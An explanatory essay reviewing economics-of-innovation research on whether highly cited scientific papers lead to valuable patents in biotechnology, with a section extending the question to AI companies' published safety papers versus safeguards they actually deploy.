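# Whether Highly Cited Research Leads to Valuable Inventions, in Biotechnology and in AI Safety

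## How papers, patents and safety measures are judged

Whether highly cited research leads to valuable inventions is a question in the economics of innovation, the field that studies how firms and countries develop or acquire new technology. It matters most in industries that rely heavily on laboratory research. A biotechnology firm may employ biologists who publish in the same journals as university professors, and file patents on the drugs, tests and methods it hopes to sell. Michelle Gittelman and Bruce Kogut, two management scholars, reported in 2003 that biotechnology firms with more highly cited papers had patents that were cited less.

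Such a split is at least possible, because different people judge papers and patents, and they hand out different rewards.

### What a paper earns and what a patent earns

When a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may read it, test it and build on it without paying. In return, the scientist gets credit for being first, which sociologists and economists call priority. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) lists the forms this credit takes: acknowledgement from later researchers who use the discovery, a reputation for ability among colleagues, a post at a prestigious institution, and the means to do more research. Coming second brings little reward, so scientists hurry to publish. Quick disclosure also helps other researchers, the economist Paul David writes in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, because they can discard a finding that proves unreliable, or confirm it and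 combine it with what they already know.

A patent is a right, granted by a government, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the date of filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The public can therefore read a patent as freely as a paper, but using the invention while the patent lasts requires the owner's permission, and the owner can charge for it.

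Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1997), in *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, argue that science treats knowledge as a public good and uses priority, the credit for being first, to get people to disclose it, while technology treats knowledge as a private good that its owner can trade. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, had already reached a stronger conclusion, that the goals of the two communities conflict in ways nobody can eliminate. Scientists want the common stock of knowledge to grow, while technologists want the income that a discovery can bring to whoever controls it.

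The two communities overlap, often in the same laboratory. Nelson (2009) notes in *Measuring knowledge spillovers* that firms frequently patent a result and publish the same material straight afterwards, partly to stop others from patenting related inventions. Journal referees judge whether the research is sound and interesting, while patent examiners judge whether it is new, useful and not obvious. Examiners don't need to consider whether anyone will buy the invention, and Nelson cites an estimate, based on data from the 1940s, that only 5 to 20% of patents become economically useful innovations. Because a patent alone shows so little about an invention's value, researchers look for other signs of it, most often citations.

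### Three kinds of citation

To illustrate the differences, suppose that in 2010 biologists at a small firm publish a paper showing that a protein triggers inflammation in the gut. In 2012 the firm applies for a patent on an antibody (a molecule that binds to one specific target) that blocks the protein.

In 2013 a university group finds the same protein in inflamed lungs and cites the 2010 paper in its own article. A reference from one scientific paper to another is called a paper citation. Researchers choose which papers to cite, though a referee may press them to add one they left out. Analysts take a large number of paper citations as evidence that other scientists found the work useful or important.

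The firm's patent also has a list of references, because an applicant has to compare the invention with what existed before, which patent lawyers call the prior art. If the 2010 paper is on that list, the patent contains a science reference, which is a reference to a scientific paper. Analysts read it as a sign that the invention drew on the science, or is at least close to it. Here the paper and the patent come from the same firm, but the patent could equally have cited a paper from a university elsewhere.

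Then in 2016 a rival files a patent on an improved antibody that patients can take less often, and lists the 2012 patent as prior art. The 2012 patent has now received a forward patent citation, meaning a citation from a later patent. Every patent starts with none, and older patents have had longer to collect them. Researchers have used counts of forward citations to measure an invention's technological and economic importance since the economist Manuel Trajtenberg argued for doing so in 1990.

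What a patent's references show depends on who added them. American applicants have a legal "duty of candor" to disclose the prior art they know of, and they or their attorneys supply much of the list. Patent examiners add more, and according to Nelson may account for up to 40% of all the citations in a patent. So the rival's scientists in the invented case may have studied the 2012 patent closely, or they may never have heard of it until an examiner added it to their application. Researchers disagree about how reliable citation counts are, but nearly all of the large studies depend on them.

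In these studies, *scientific quality* means how often other papers cite a paper, or the standing of the journal that published it. It is a proxy for esteem among scientists, not for truth, because a startling claim can collect citations from people who are failing to replicate it.

Researchers estimate *invention value*, or what an invention is worth, in several ways. The most common is to count forward citations, which are citations from later patents. Another is to check whether the owner renews the patent. Most patent offices charge fees to keep a patent in force, so an owner who keeps paying presumably expects to earn more than the fee. Some economists look at how a firm's share price moves when the patent office grants the patent, and others ask inventors what they think the patent is worth. Renewals and share prices measure a patent's value to its owner, which can be high because the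 patent blocks a competitor, even if no patient benefits.

### Why a firm publishes at all

Companies publish research even though doing so can give knowledge away. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) treats this as a tension within the firm between scientists who want to publish and an employer that disclosure may hurt. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts firms' motives into five groups. The studies most often discussed access to outside knowledge and resources (35.4%) and attracting and keeping researchers (33.5%), though these percentages don't measure how strongly each motive influences firms. The other three motives were reputation, support for patent strategy, and help in bringing products to market.

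The evidence for the hiring motive is unusually direct. Many scientists have what Stern calls a "taste" for science, and he tried to measure how much pay they would give up for it. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person. Comparing pay across different scientists would mislead, because the ablest researchers tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Firms that allowed publication offered about 25% less on average, so a biologist might choose between $80,000 at a firm that forbids publishing and $60,000 at one that permits it. The sample was small and came from one profession, and the result appears only when the comparison stays within one person's offers. Still, a gap of that size suggests that for some firms, allowing publication costs less than the extra salary they would otherwise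 have to pay.

Access to outside research is a different sort of reason. Basic research costs a firm money, and most of the results leak out to competitors. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that firms often do it for another benefit, which is that they learn enough to recognise, take in and use what others discover. They call this ability *absorptive capacity*, and it depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. An engineer who has never worked on a subject can read a paper about it and miss what matters. A firm with enough background can exploit an outside discovery early, or at least become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

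Cohen and Levinthal tested a consequence of the idea on about 1,300 lines of business. Findings in basic science are seldom in a form that suits a company's needs, so they should be harder to absorb than findings in applied science, and a firm that depends on them should have to do more research of its own. The data roughly matched this prediction. Firms spent more on research relative to their sales where basic science mattered more to their industry's technology (a coefficient of 0.189 in the main estimate), while the coefficient for applied science was slightly negative (−0.080). Computer science was an exception. It was classed as an applied field, but its results resembled those for a basic one, perhaps because it was moving so fast.

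This evidence concerns spending on research, but a firm could do research without publishing it. Rotolo and colleagues trace the explanation for why firms publish to Rosenberg (1990), *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, which describes basic research as an "admission ticket" to the knowledge held in academic networks. University scientists share data, materials and early results with people who share in return, and they may shut out those who only listen. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*, describes this exchange as a kind of barter. A published paper signals that the firm also has tacit knowledge, the know-how that never gets written down, and builds the technical reputation the firm needs for others to trade with it.

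A firm may publish a result to keep a field open for itself, because nobody else can patent the result as new once it is in print. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of Merck, a drug company that decided in 1994 to put data on human gene sequences into the public domain. This prevented others from privatising genes that Merck might later need to develop drugs.

If a firm publishes mainly to please the scientists it wants to hire, citations to its papers reflect what those scientists' colleagues think of the work, and there is no particular reason to expect its patents to be better. If it publishes to join the discussions where useful discoveries first come up, its good papers and valuable inventions should go together. Stern points out that a firm can have both motives. His wage data show that the taste for science is real, but not how much the firm's inventions gain from it.

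### The same question for AI safety

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish *safety papers*, which are public research papers by an AI company on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. A safety paper can win academic esteem through citations, acceptance at a selective conference or a prize, whether or not the company uses the idea. A *deployed safety practice* is a measure that a company uses when it trains, tests, releases or runs a model. For example, a safety paper might describe a program that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks those that ask for help with making a weapon. The paper may become famous even if the company never uses the program. If the company runs the program on its public chatbot, the program is a deployed safety practice, even if nobody cites the paper. To find out whether a company uses a safeguard,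 outsiders usually turn first to the *system card*, the document that an AI company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Because the company writes the card and chooses what to include, a safeguard's appearance there is evidence that the company uses it, but only weak evidence that it works.

Such a measure is harder to value than a drug. A drug normally has a patent and clinical trial results, and later a price and sales figures. The blocking program has no separate price, since customers pay for the chatbot as a whole. The company may keep the method secret or give it away in the hope that competitors will adopt it, so there may be no patent for later patents to cite. Much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, and it consists of harm that does not happen, which nobody can count directly. The remaining evidence is whether companies use the measure, what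 they changed to use it, and how well it holds up in tests. Use is a cruder standard than invention value, because a company may adopt a weak safeguard that is cheap and reject a strong one that slows the product.

Researchers have given three main answers to whether highly cited research leads to valuable inventions in biotechnology, and each can also apply to AI safety. The first is that scientists and markets select ideas by different criteria, so the work that earns a firm esteem adds little to the value of its inventions and may even reduce it. The second is that valuable inventions tend to come from excellent science, so a firm that draws on the best papers will on average produce better patents. The third is that the quality of the science matters less than the people and organisation around it, especially whether someone in the firm understands both the research and the product and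 has the standing to carry an idea from one to the other.

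## The case that science and markets reward different work

Researchers produce far more ideas than anyone can follow up, so each community of scientists or inventors has to choose which ones to keep, cite and build on. The rule it uses to choose is its *selection logic*. Gittelman and Kogut (2003) argue in *Does Good Science Lead to Valuable Knowledge?* that science and technology have different selection logics and that biotechnology firms have to work under both. The analogy is with evolution, where a trait that helps an animal in one environment may not help it in another.

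On this argument, scientists reward work that helps them answer their own field's questions. A patent becomes influential when people want the product, other inventors see ways to develop it further, and its legal claims cover something competitors need. Because these tests differ, a paper can impress scientists without leading to an influential patent, even if the same people wrote both.

### What scientists reward

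The claim about scientists comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who set out the idea of a reward system of science at the end of the 1950s. *The reward system of science* lists the four norms he thought scientists share: they should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, treat findings as common property, put the truth ahead of personal interest, and doubt everything until someone has tested it. Merton thought the main goal of science was the "extension of certified knowledge", and scientists earn recognition by contributing to it. None of the four norms concerns whether a finding is useful outside science.

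Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, gave economic reasons for such a system. According to AcaWiki's summary, one of their starting points is that monitoring scientific work is very costly for outsiders. A funder can check that a biologist turns up at the laboratory, but can't easily tell whether she is working on a good idea. The funder therefore has to reward results, and usually needs other biologists to judge them.

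David describes the resulting pay as having two parts. One is a fixed salary, often tied to teaching, which protects the scientist when a line of research fails. The other depends on how expert colleagues judge her results and whether they accept that she was the first to reach them.

If colleagues decide what counts as significant, a scientist does best by working on problems whose answers will help colleagues. According to David, this biases research toward "research spillovers" rather than "product-design spillovers". A spillover is a benefit that goes to someone other than the producer. For instance, a biologist might be able to work out either how a protein triggers inflammation or how to stop a protein-based drug from spoiling in a warm warehouse. The first answer could help hundreds of laboratories with their own experiments. The second could be worth more to patients, but few other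 scientists would have a reason to cite it.

Citations also depend on who wrote the paper. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he describes a study of American physicists by the sociologist Stephen Cole. Cole compared papers of roughly equal quality, judged by how many citations they eventually collected, and found that colleagues cited those by well-known authors sooner. Lesser-known physicists had a similar advantage if they worked in a highly rated department. Cole's result is about how quickly papers are recognized, and Merton says only that reputation helps "somewhat". Still, a biotechnology firm that brings in a famous professor as co-author can probably expect faster citations for the same finding, while a competitor reading the firm's patents has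 less reason to care about the professor's name.

A few papers also receive a large share of all citations. Merton cites a twenty-year count in which 58% of the publications cited at least once had a single citation, and 0.3% had more than a hundred. A firm with a few dozen papers may therefore owe most of its scientific standing to one or two of them.

### What makes a patent influential

The hypothetical firm from the previous section published a paper on a protein that triggers gut inflammation, then patented an antibody that blocks it. Even if the paper becomes famous for overturning an accepted theory of inflammation, the patent may attract few citations. Patients may already have a cheap treatment that works, leaving little demand for another. The antibody may cause side effects that nobody knows how to remove, which leaves other inventors with no technical opportunity to build on it.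 Or the patent's claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing, may be so narrow that competitors can ignore them.

Real papers show the same divergence. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) matched the references in American patents granted from 1976 to 2013 with the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. It found about 919,000 papers cited by at least one patent, around 4% of the database. The following papers come from its lists of the ten papers most cited by other papers and the ten most cited by patents.

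| Subject of the paper | Year | Citations from papers | Citations from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the amount of protein in a sample | 1951 | 275,527 | 247 |
| BLAST, a tool for finding similar gene or protein sequences | 1990 | 35,800 | 1,235 |
| Growing cells that make a single chosen antibody | 1975 | 11,000 | 1,749 |
| How well proteins tolerate changes to their building blocks | 1990 | 385 | 2,748 |
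| Crystalline solids, in a journal on drug delivery | 2001 | 276 | 1,473 |

The 1951 paper describes a routine laboratory method, so scientists cite it very often, but few inventions depend on it specifically. The patent data also start 25 years after it was published. The paper on crystalline solids shows nearly the reverse pattern. BLAST is the only paper on both lists.

Four of the ten papers that patents cite most are about the effects of changing individual amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. The likely reason is legal. A firm that patents a protein usually wants its claims to cover slightly altered versions too, so that a competitor can't change one amino acid and sell the result. Applicants and examiners then argue over whether an altered protein would still work, and they cite papers on that question. Such a paper can therefore collect thousands of patent citations without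 having inspired any inventions.

Ke's counts show how many patents cite a paper, not how valuable those patents are. Gittelman and Kogut tried to measure the influence of the patents themselves.

### The patents of 116 biotechnology firms

Gittelman and Kogut collected nearly 7,000 papers that 116 American biotechnology firms published from 1988 to 1994, and about 1,200 of the firms' patents from 1992 to 1995. They measured scientific quality by the average number of citations to a firm's papers, and invention value by citations to its patents from later patents.

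Most patents get few citations and a handful get a great many, so an ordinary regression fits them badly. Gittelman and Kogut used negative binomial regression instead, a method designed for counts that vary this much. It assumes that

*expected patent citations = exp(b₀ + b₁ × average citations to the firm's papers + b₂ × science intensity + …)*

The researchers estimate each *b* from the data, and the dots stand for the other characteristics they hold constant, such as how much a firm publishes and collaborates. The coefficient *b₁* therefore compares firms that are about equally involved in science but whose papers differ in how often other scientists cite them.

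They estimated *b₁* at −0.14. Because the formula is exponential, each extra unit of average paper citations multiplies the expected number of patent citations by exp(−0.14), or about 0.87. So if the model predicts 10 citations for a patent at one firm, it predicts 8.7, or about 13% fewer, for a similar patent at a firm whose average paper citations are one unit higher.

Whether 13% is a lot depends on how big a unit is, so the elasticity they also report is more helpful. It is −0.05, a small negative effect, which means that a firm with 1% more citations per paper had about 0.05% fewer citations per patent. If one firm's papers had twice as many citations as another's, its patents would have only about 3 to 5% fewer, depending on how one extends the estimate to such a large difference. For the two figures to be consistent, a full unit must be a large step for a typical firm.

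The coefficient on science intensity was positive. Science intensity measures how heavily the inventions draw on science, whether or not other scientists admire that science. Publishing, collaborating, and having patent-publishers (people named both as inventors on a firm's patents and as authors on its papers) were also associated with patented inventions. These results make it hard to argue that science is a waste of time for a biotechnology firm. However, among firms otherwise similarly involved in science, those with famous papers tended to have weaker patents.

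The negative coefficient warrants caution. Average paper citations are measured for each firm, so all the patents a firm files at about the same time share the same value. The 1,200 patents therefore provide much less information than 1,200 independent observations would. A comparison between firms can also pick up differences unrelated to selection logics. For example, one firm might study the basic biology of gene therapy while another improves blood tests. If scientists cite gene therapy papers more and blood-test patents attract more citations, a negative coefficient could appear even though no firm's science reduced its patents' citations.

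One way to deal with this is to add firm fixed effects, which compare each firm only with itself at different times. Anything permanent about the firm, such as its founders or its main field, drops out of the comparison. When Gittelman and Kogut did this, the result was significant only at the 10% level. If there were no relationship, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten, and most researchers ask for one in twenty. With only four years of patents, no firm had much time to change, so the test was weak and doesn't show that the effect is absent. Still, the result means that most of the evidence comes from differences between firms, where other explanations are easiest to find.

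The paper also reports two different values for the raw correlation, the association before any adjustment. The text gives 0.36, which would be moderate, while the table gives 0.07, which is close to none. Anyone who repeats the analysis should first find out which is right. Both figures are positive, so the negative sign seems to depend on what the model holds constant.

### Following famous papers into patents

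The models of the 116 firms don't connect any particular paper with any particular patent. A firm could have a famous paper on brain development and an obscure patent on a blood test, and the two would count as a pair even though they were unrelated. So Gittelman and Kogut ran a second test that traced individual papers to the patents that cited them.

The study compared 106 highly cited papers with 106 control papers. The highly cited papers had 232 citing patents and the controls had 44, or about 2.2 patents per paper against 0.4. Patents therefore cited the highly cited papers more than five times as often, though a citation doesn't prove that the invention drew on the paper. This part of the result is evidence against the idea that inventors have no use for the science that scientists admire.

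But later patents cited those 232 patents less. The coefficient was −0.81, so the expected number of citations to a patent that cited a famous paper was about 56% lower than for a comparable patent that cited a control paper (exp(−0.81) ≈ 0.44). Because there were five times as many of them, the patents that cited famous papers may still have received more citations in total. The effect per patent is much larger than the one in the models of the 116 firms.

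One weakness of the comparison is that only 44 patents cited the 106 control papers. Unless some patents cited several of them, at least 62 control papers had no citing patent. The 44 patents therefore cite only the minority of little-known papers that somebody found useful. An inventor who cites a little-known paper probably sought it out because it solved a specific problem, whereas almost anyone working in a field can cite its most famous paper as background. If so, the 44 patents may be unusually good, which would make the famous papers look worse by comparison.

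In a second sample, Gittelman and Kogut compared each firm's most highly cited paper with its median paper by citations. The coefficient of 0.11 implies about 12% more citations for patents that drew on the top paper, but it was not statistically significant.

This second sample is arguably fairer, because both papers come from the same firm, with the same management and budget. The penalty for famous papers disappears in it. A real effect could still go undetected in a small sample, but one as large as −0.81 would be harder to miss. The two samples' results may differ at least partly because the firms that wrote the famous papers differ from those that wrote the controls.

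### Unrelated or opposed?

The theory that science and markets reward different work predicts a weak link between citations and patent value, so it doesn't explain the negative results, even if they are correct. If scientific appeal and commercial appeal were unrelated, patents based on famous papers would be as good on average as patents based on obscure ones, and the coefficient would be zero. In practice it would probably be slightly above zero, because both kinds of appeal depend partly on whether a finding is true. A false finding will probably disappoint the scientists who try to extend it, and it won't make a working drug either. A negative link needs some further cause that makes patents worse, or makes them look worse, where the science is most admired.

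Gittelman and Kogut proposed only that important papers would be "no more likely" than others to lead to influential patents. Their estimates were negative, and the paper's abstract describes the two logics as "different and conflicting". The theory supports calling them different, but the claim that they conflict depends mostly on the negative estimates.

Dasgupta and David described two reward systems that conflict over who may use a discovery, and the discovery in dispute can be an excellent one. They did not predict that good science would make for worse inventions. David calls the two systems complementary and argues that neither performs well for long without the other. His argument concerns society as a whole, so a single firm might still lose by paying for research that mainly helps others, but the argument does not imply that the firm's own patents would be worse.

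Ke's much larger data set points to a weak positive link between citations from papers and citations from patents. Among papers that at least one patent cites, he found a rank correlation of 0.228, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.251 when he included some 15.7 million biomedical papers, most of which no patent has ever cited. Of the 1% of papers that patents cite most, only 18% are also in the top 1% by citations from papers. This overlap is small, as Ke says, but it would be about 1% if the two rankings were unrelated. These figures don't show whether the patents that cite highly cited papers are any good, the question on which Gittelman and Kogut found a negative link.

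### What could turn a weak link into a negative one

One possible cause is crowding. A famous finding attracts many firms, and each patents its own small variation. Any one patent may therefore cover very little, and later inventors can choose among dozens of similar ones to cite. The 232 patents that drew on 106 famous papers fit this explanation well. However, a crowded field also produces more later patents, which must cite earlier work, so the first few patents should be cited much more than the latecomers.

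Researchers could test this with the kind of data Gittelman and Kogut collected. They would count the patents citing each paper, rank those patents by filing date, and add both the count and the rank to the model. If crowding is the cause, the −0.81 should shrink toward zero once the comparison is between patents filed equally early in equally crowded fields.

Writing papers for leading journals may also leave scientists less time to turn an early result into something that can be manufactured and sold. Stern found that firms that allow publication pay scientists less, but a firm that hires good scientists cheaply this way may also have to let them choose problems that impress their colleagues.

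Gittelman (2007), in *Does Geography Matter for Science-Based Firms?*, reports evidence that fits this explanation. She studied 5,143 papers that small biotechnology firms wrote with outside collaborators, and looked at whether the firms' own patents later cited them. Some teams were based in one region and others were spread across continents, with co-authors about 1,500 miles apart on average. Other scientists cited the dispersed teams' papers more than the nearby teams' papers, but the firms' own patents were less likely to cite them. High status in the scientific community also raised citations from papers and lowered citations from the firm's patents.

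Here the link really is negative, and the sample is large, but it concerns whether a firm uses its own paper, not how good the resulting patent is. A firm that doesn't use its paper also may not have neglected it. A small firm, for example, may work with an eminent professor on the other side of the country to build its reputation or to hear about new results early, without ever expecting a patent.

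The results for the 116 firms give little support to the idea that writing papers diverts scientists from development. If it did, firms that published a lot should have had weaker inventions, and they didn't. The version with firm fixed effects is a more direct test, because it measures whether a firm's patents became less influential as its papers became more famous. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it isn't conclusive. Citation data can't show directly how people spent their time. Researchers would need records of who worked on what, which firms rarely share.

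A negative link between exciting science and valuable patents could appear even if the science did nothing to make the patents worse. Suppose a firm considers 100 projects, of which half are exciting to scientists and half could lead to a good product, with no connection between the two. Then 25 projects are both exciting and marketable, 25 are only exciting, 25 are only marketable, and 25 are neither. The firm drops the last group. Of the 50 exciting projects it keeps, half are marketable. All 25 of the unexciting ones it keeps are marketable, since that was the only reason to keep them. Anyone who looked only at the surviving projects would conclude that exciting science makes for worse products, though there was no link among the original 100. Checking for this would require a list of the projects that firms rejected, which neither papers nor patents contain.

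The last possible explanation is timing. Famous papers may tend to report early-stage science, such as a new mechanism in the cell, and it can take many years to learn how to make a product from it. A patent on such a discovery would be cited late, so a study that covered too few years would underestimate its value.

There is good evidence that inventors use this kind of science. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) compares basic papers, which study how living things work, with clinical papers, which study patients and treatments. Among papers cited by at least one patent, moderately basic papers have 14.9% more patent citations than comparable clinical papers, and highly basic papers have 11.8% more. The most novel papers have 13.5% more than papers that are not novel. These figures count the patents that cite each paper, so they help explain why the famous papers in the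 second test had so many citing patents, but not why later inventors cited those patents so little.

In Ke's data, the typical paper's yearly citations from other papers peaked after 4 years, and those from patents after 8. Only 30% of the papers that patents eventually cited had a patent citation within five years. Ke dated patents by when they were granted, so part of the delay is examination time. Even so, these figures make the time between papers and patents in Gittelman and Kogut's study look very short. Their papers run to 1994 and their patents stop in 1995, so many of the patents must have been under way before the firm's most recent papers came out. A firm may turn its own findings into patents faster than outsiders do, but the main models still can't show much about whether a good paper leads to a good patent, because the patent often came first.

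The study also counted later citations over a short period. It appeared in 2003, so it can have followed even the oldest patents for only about a decade. If early-stage science explains the negative link, the gap should narrow over time and perhaps reverse. Of the four explanations, this is the easiest to check today. The patents date from 1992 to 1995, so anyone with a list of the 116 firms could now recount the patents' citations over a full twenty years.

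## The case that excellent science leads to valuable inventions

People who disagree with Gittelman and Kogut can accept that scientists and companies want different things, but they think the same findings often serve both. If a biologist discovers how a family of proteins changes shape, other biologists can build on her work and cite her paper. A drug company may use the same discovery to work out which of those proteins a drug could block. A deep finding applies to many problems, in industry as well as in science, so the papers that scientists admire most should also help inventors most.

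Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an article from Northwestern University's business school, gives the example of a heat-loving microbe from Yellowstone. Researchers first studied it out of curiosity, but one of its proteins later helped scientists develop tools for cloning genes, which the biotechnology industry came to depend on. A single example can't settle the question, because anyone can pick a discovery that led to something useful and leave out those that didn't. Supporting the claim requires an explanation of why admired science should help inventors, and evidence from a large number of patents.

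### How science guides an inventor's search

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search for combinations of components that work well together. They argue that science helps most when the components are "highly coupled", meaning that how well one component works depends on which others the inventor has chosen.

Suppose a firm wants to improve an antibody, and at each of ten positions it can keep the original building block or use one alternative. If the positions don't affect one another, the firm can test the original antibody and each single change, 11 tests in all, and keep every change that helps. If they do, a change that does harm alone may help in combination with another, so the firm can be sure of finding the best antibody only by testing all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions.

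Suppose a published study shows that only four of the ten positions matter. If the positions are independent, the firm needs 5 tests instead of 11, which saves 6. In the harder case, where the positions are coupled, it needs 2⁴ = 16 tests instead of 1,024, which saves 1,008.

Fleming and Sorenson argue that science also leads inventors more directly to combinations that work, and gives them a reason to continue after bad results. A team whose first 50 antibodies fail may give up if it is guessing, but keep going if it understands why a good one should exist. When components are independent, trial and error works well enough that science adds little. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares working with independent components to crossing sloping hills, which a firm can do without a map, and working with interdependent ones to finding a way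 through high peaks, where it needs one.

Fleming and Sorenson tested their theory on 16,822 American patents from May and June 1990, according to the literature review in Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019), *Science quality and the value of inventions*. Only 2,919 of the patents cited scientific publications. Patents with 10% more science references had about 1% more citations from later patents (an elasticity of about 0.1). Fleming and Sorenson report that the patent data also support their claim about coupling.

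However, the theory compares inventors who use science with inventors who don't, and doesn't specify how good the science has to be. The claim that excellent science leads to valuable inventions also assumes that the papers scientists cite most are the best guides for inventors. This seems likely for a paper that explains how a whole class of molecules behaves, since it would apply to many inventions, but less likely for one that became famous by reporting a strange result nobody can yet explain.

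### The papers that patents cite

If excellent science leads to valuable inventions, inventors should at least use highly cited papers more than others. Poege and colleagues describe an early test, *Research excellence and patented innovation* (Hicks, Breitzman and colleagues, 2000). It covered papers from 1993 to 1995 with at least one American author. American inventors' patents from 1997 cited about 6,600 of these papers. A paper among the 1% most cited by other scientists was about nine times as likely to be cited in a patent as a randomly chosen American paper.

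Poege and colleagues repeated this analysis on a far larger scale, matching 4.8 million patent families from 1985 to 2012 with 43 million papers from all fields of research. A patent family is the group of patents that protect one invention in different countries, so counting families counts each invention once. About 948,000 of the families cited at least one of the papers. The team that developed the matching method checked samples by hand and found that 99% of the matches were correct.

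Poege and colleagues ranked papers by how many citations they received from other papers in the first three years after publication. Patents almost never cited papers in the bottom half. They cited about 40% of the papers in the top 1%, over 60% of those in the top 0.1%, and about 80% of those in the top 0.01%. A paper in this last group was cited by 23 patent families on average.

These numbers are compatible with the small overlap Ke found between the papers scientists cite most and the papers patents cite most. Most very famous papers are cited by at least one patent, but that is much easier to achieve than being among the papers patents cite most.

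In *Technological impact of biomedical research*, Ke studied which kinds of biomedical papers attract patent citations, sorting about 3.7 million papers from 1980 to 1999 by the subject terms that librarians had assigned to them. A paper counted as clinical if its terms referred only to humans, highly basic if they referred only to cells or animals, and moderately basic if they referred to both. Patents cited 4.5% of the clinical papers, 13.8% of the highly basic ones and 18.8% of the moderately basic ones.

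With other differences between the papers held constant, such as the journals that published them, the odds of a patent citation were 104% higher for highly basic papers than for clinical papers, and 147% higher for moderately basic ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) These results fit the idea that deep findings help inventors, but they also suggest a limit, because the papers most likely to be cited in a patent connected basic biology with human patients or tissue.

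Ke measured a paper's novelty by counting its pairs of subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. Patents cited 7.9% of papers with no new pair and 14.0% of the most novel papers, whose adjusted odds of being cited by a patent were 65% higher. His model also implies that a paper with twice as many scientific citations as an otherwise similar paper has about 68% higher odds of a patent citation.

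### What the citing patents are worth

A patent that cites a famous paper may still be worthless, so we also need to compare the patents themselves. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017), the research that Kellogg Insight describes, does this. It links nearly 5 million American patents and 32 million papers in one network of citations, and measures how many steps separate each paper from the nearest patent. About 80% of papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent, directly or through other papers, and 61% of patents were connected back to a paper. The 80% includes papers that are several citations away from the nearest patent and may have contributed nothing to it.

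Patents that cited a paper directly were 52% more likely than other patents to become highly cited, and their owners were more likely to renew them. This comparison doesn't separate papers by quality, so it can't show whether better science is associated with better patents.

Poege and colleagues ranked patents by the papers they cite. If a patent cited several papers, they used the one with the most citations. They compared each patent with others in the same field of technology and filing year, because a patent with 14 citations may be exceptional in a field where patents are rarely cited but only slightly above average where citations are common. To do this, they subtracted the average value for the field and year from each patent's value, then added back the average for all patents to keep the numbers on a familiar scale.

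The table compares patents whose best paper was in the bottom tenth for scientific quality, patents whose best paper was in the top tenth, and patents that cited no paper.

| Measure of invention value | No science reference | Bottom tenth | Top tenth | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations from American patents within five years | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Citations from the European Patent Office within five years | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
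| Stock market value (dollars) | 13.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Inventors' own estimates (euros) | 11.9 | 8.3 | 24.5 | 3.0 |

The patents in the bottom tenth did no better than patents that cite no science. So the advantage that Ahmadpoor and Jones found for patents close to science seems to come from the ones that cite good science.

The European figures are a useful check on the American ones because they include only citations that patent examiners supplied. Companies and their lawyers can't have produced the gap in the European figures by citing one another's best-known patents.

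Poege and colleagues describe the high-ranking patents overall as "twice as valuable" as the low-ranking ones. That is right for American citations, but in stock market value the gap is only about 33%, or about 25% when the high-ranking patents are compared with patents that cite no science. The published table gives the units only as dollars and euros. They are presumably millions, since no company would patent an invention worth 13 dollars, but the ratios are safer to use.

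Both money measures have problems. The stock market value exists only for listed companies, and it counts only the change in share price when the American patent office grants the patent. Investors may already have read the application or seen the patent granted in another country, in which case the share price already included part of the patent's value. This could make the gap look smaller than it is.

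The inventors' estimates come from a survey that asked for the lowest price the owner should have accepted from a competitor, given everything the inventor knew by the time of the survey. This is a more direct measure of what a patent is worth. But inventors answered for only 227 patents in the top group and 349 in the bottom group, so the estimate of a threefold gap is imprecise. Inventors may also value a patent more highly because it draws on famous research.

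### How much of the gap survives closer comparison

A comparison within field and year still mixes very different patents. Large drug companies, for example, may both follow the best science and have the money to develop what they find. Poege and colleagues therefore estimated a model of roughly this form:

*log(1 + patent citations) = b₁ × log(1 + citations to its best paper) + b₂ × (1 if it cites any paper) + average for its field and year + …*

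The dots stand for whatever else they held constant. In the simplest version, *b₁* was 0.082, so a patent whose best paper had ten times as many citations would itself have about 21% more citations (10^0.082 ≈ 1.21). The next table converts their other estimates in the same way.

| Held constant, besides field and year | Change in citations from American patents | Change in stock market value |
|---|---|---|
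| Nothing else | 21% more | 5% more |
| The applicant | 14% more | 2% more |
| The numbers of inventors, patent references and science references | 9% more | 10% less |
| All of these | 6% more | 1% more |

For patent citations, the link weakens with each set of controls but doesn't disappear. Some of the weakening is a proper correction. A patent that lists 30 papers is more likely to include a famous one by chance than a patent that lists two, so the model has to account for the number of references.

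Other controls may remove some of the science's real effect. If a company reads an exciting paper and puts ten inventors on the project instead of three, the paper improves the patent partly through the larger team. Holding the number of inventors constant hides that contribution. Poege and colleagues make the same point about their controls in general. If the link is causal at all, the true figure is probably between 6% and 21%.

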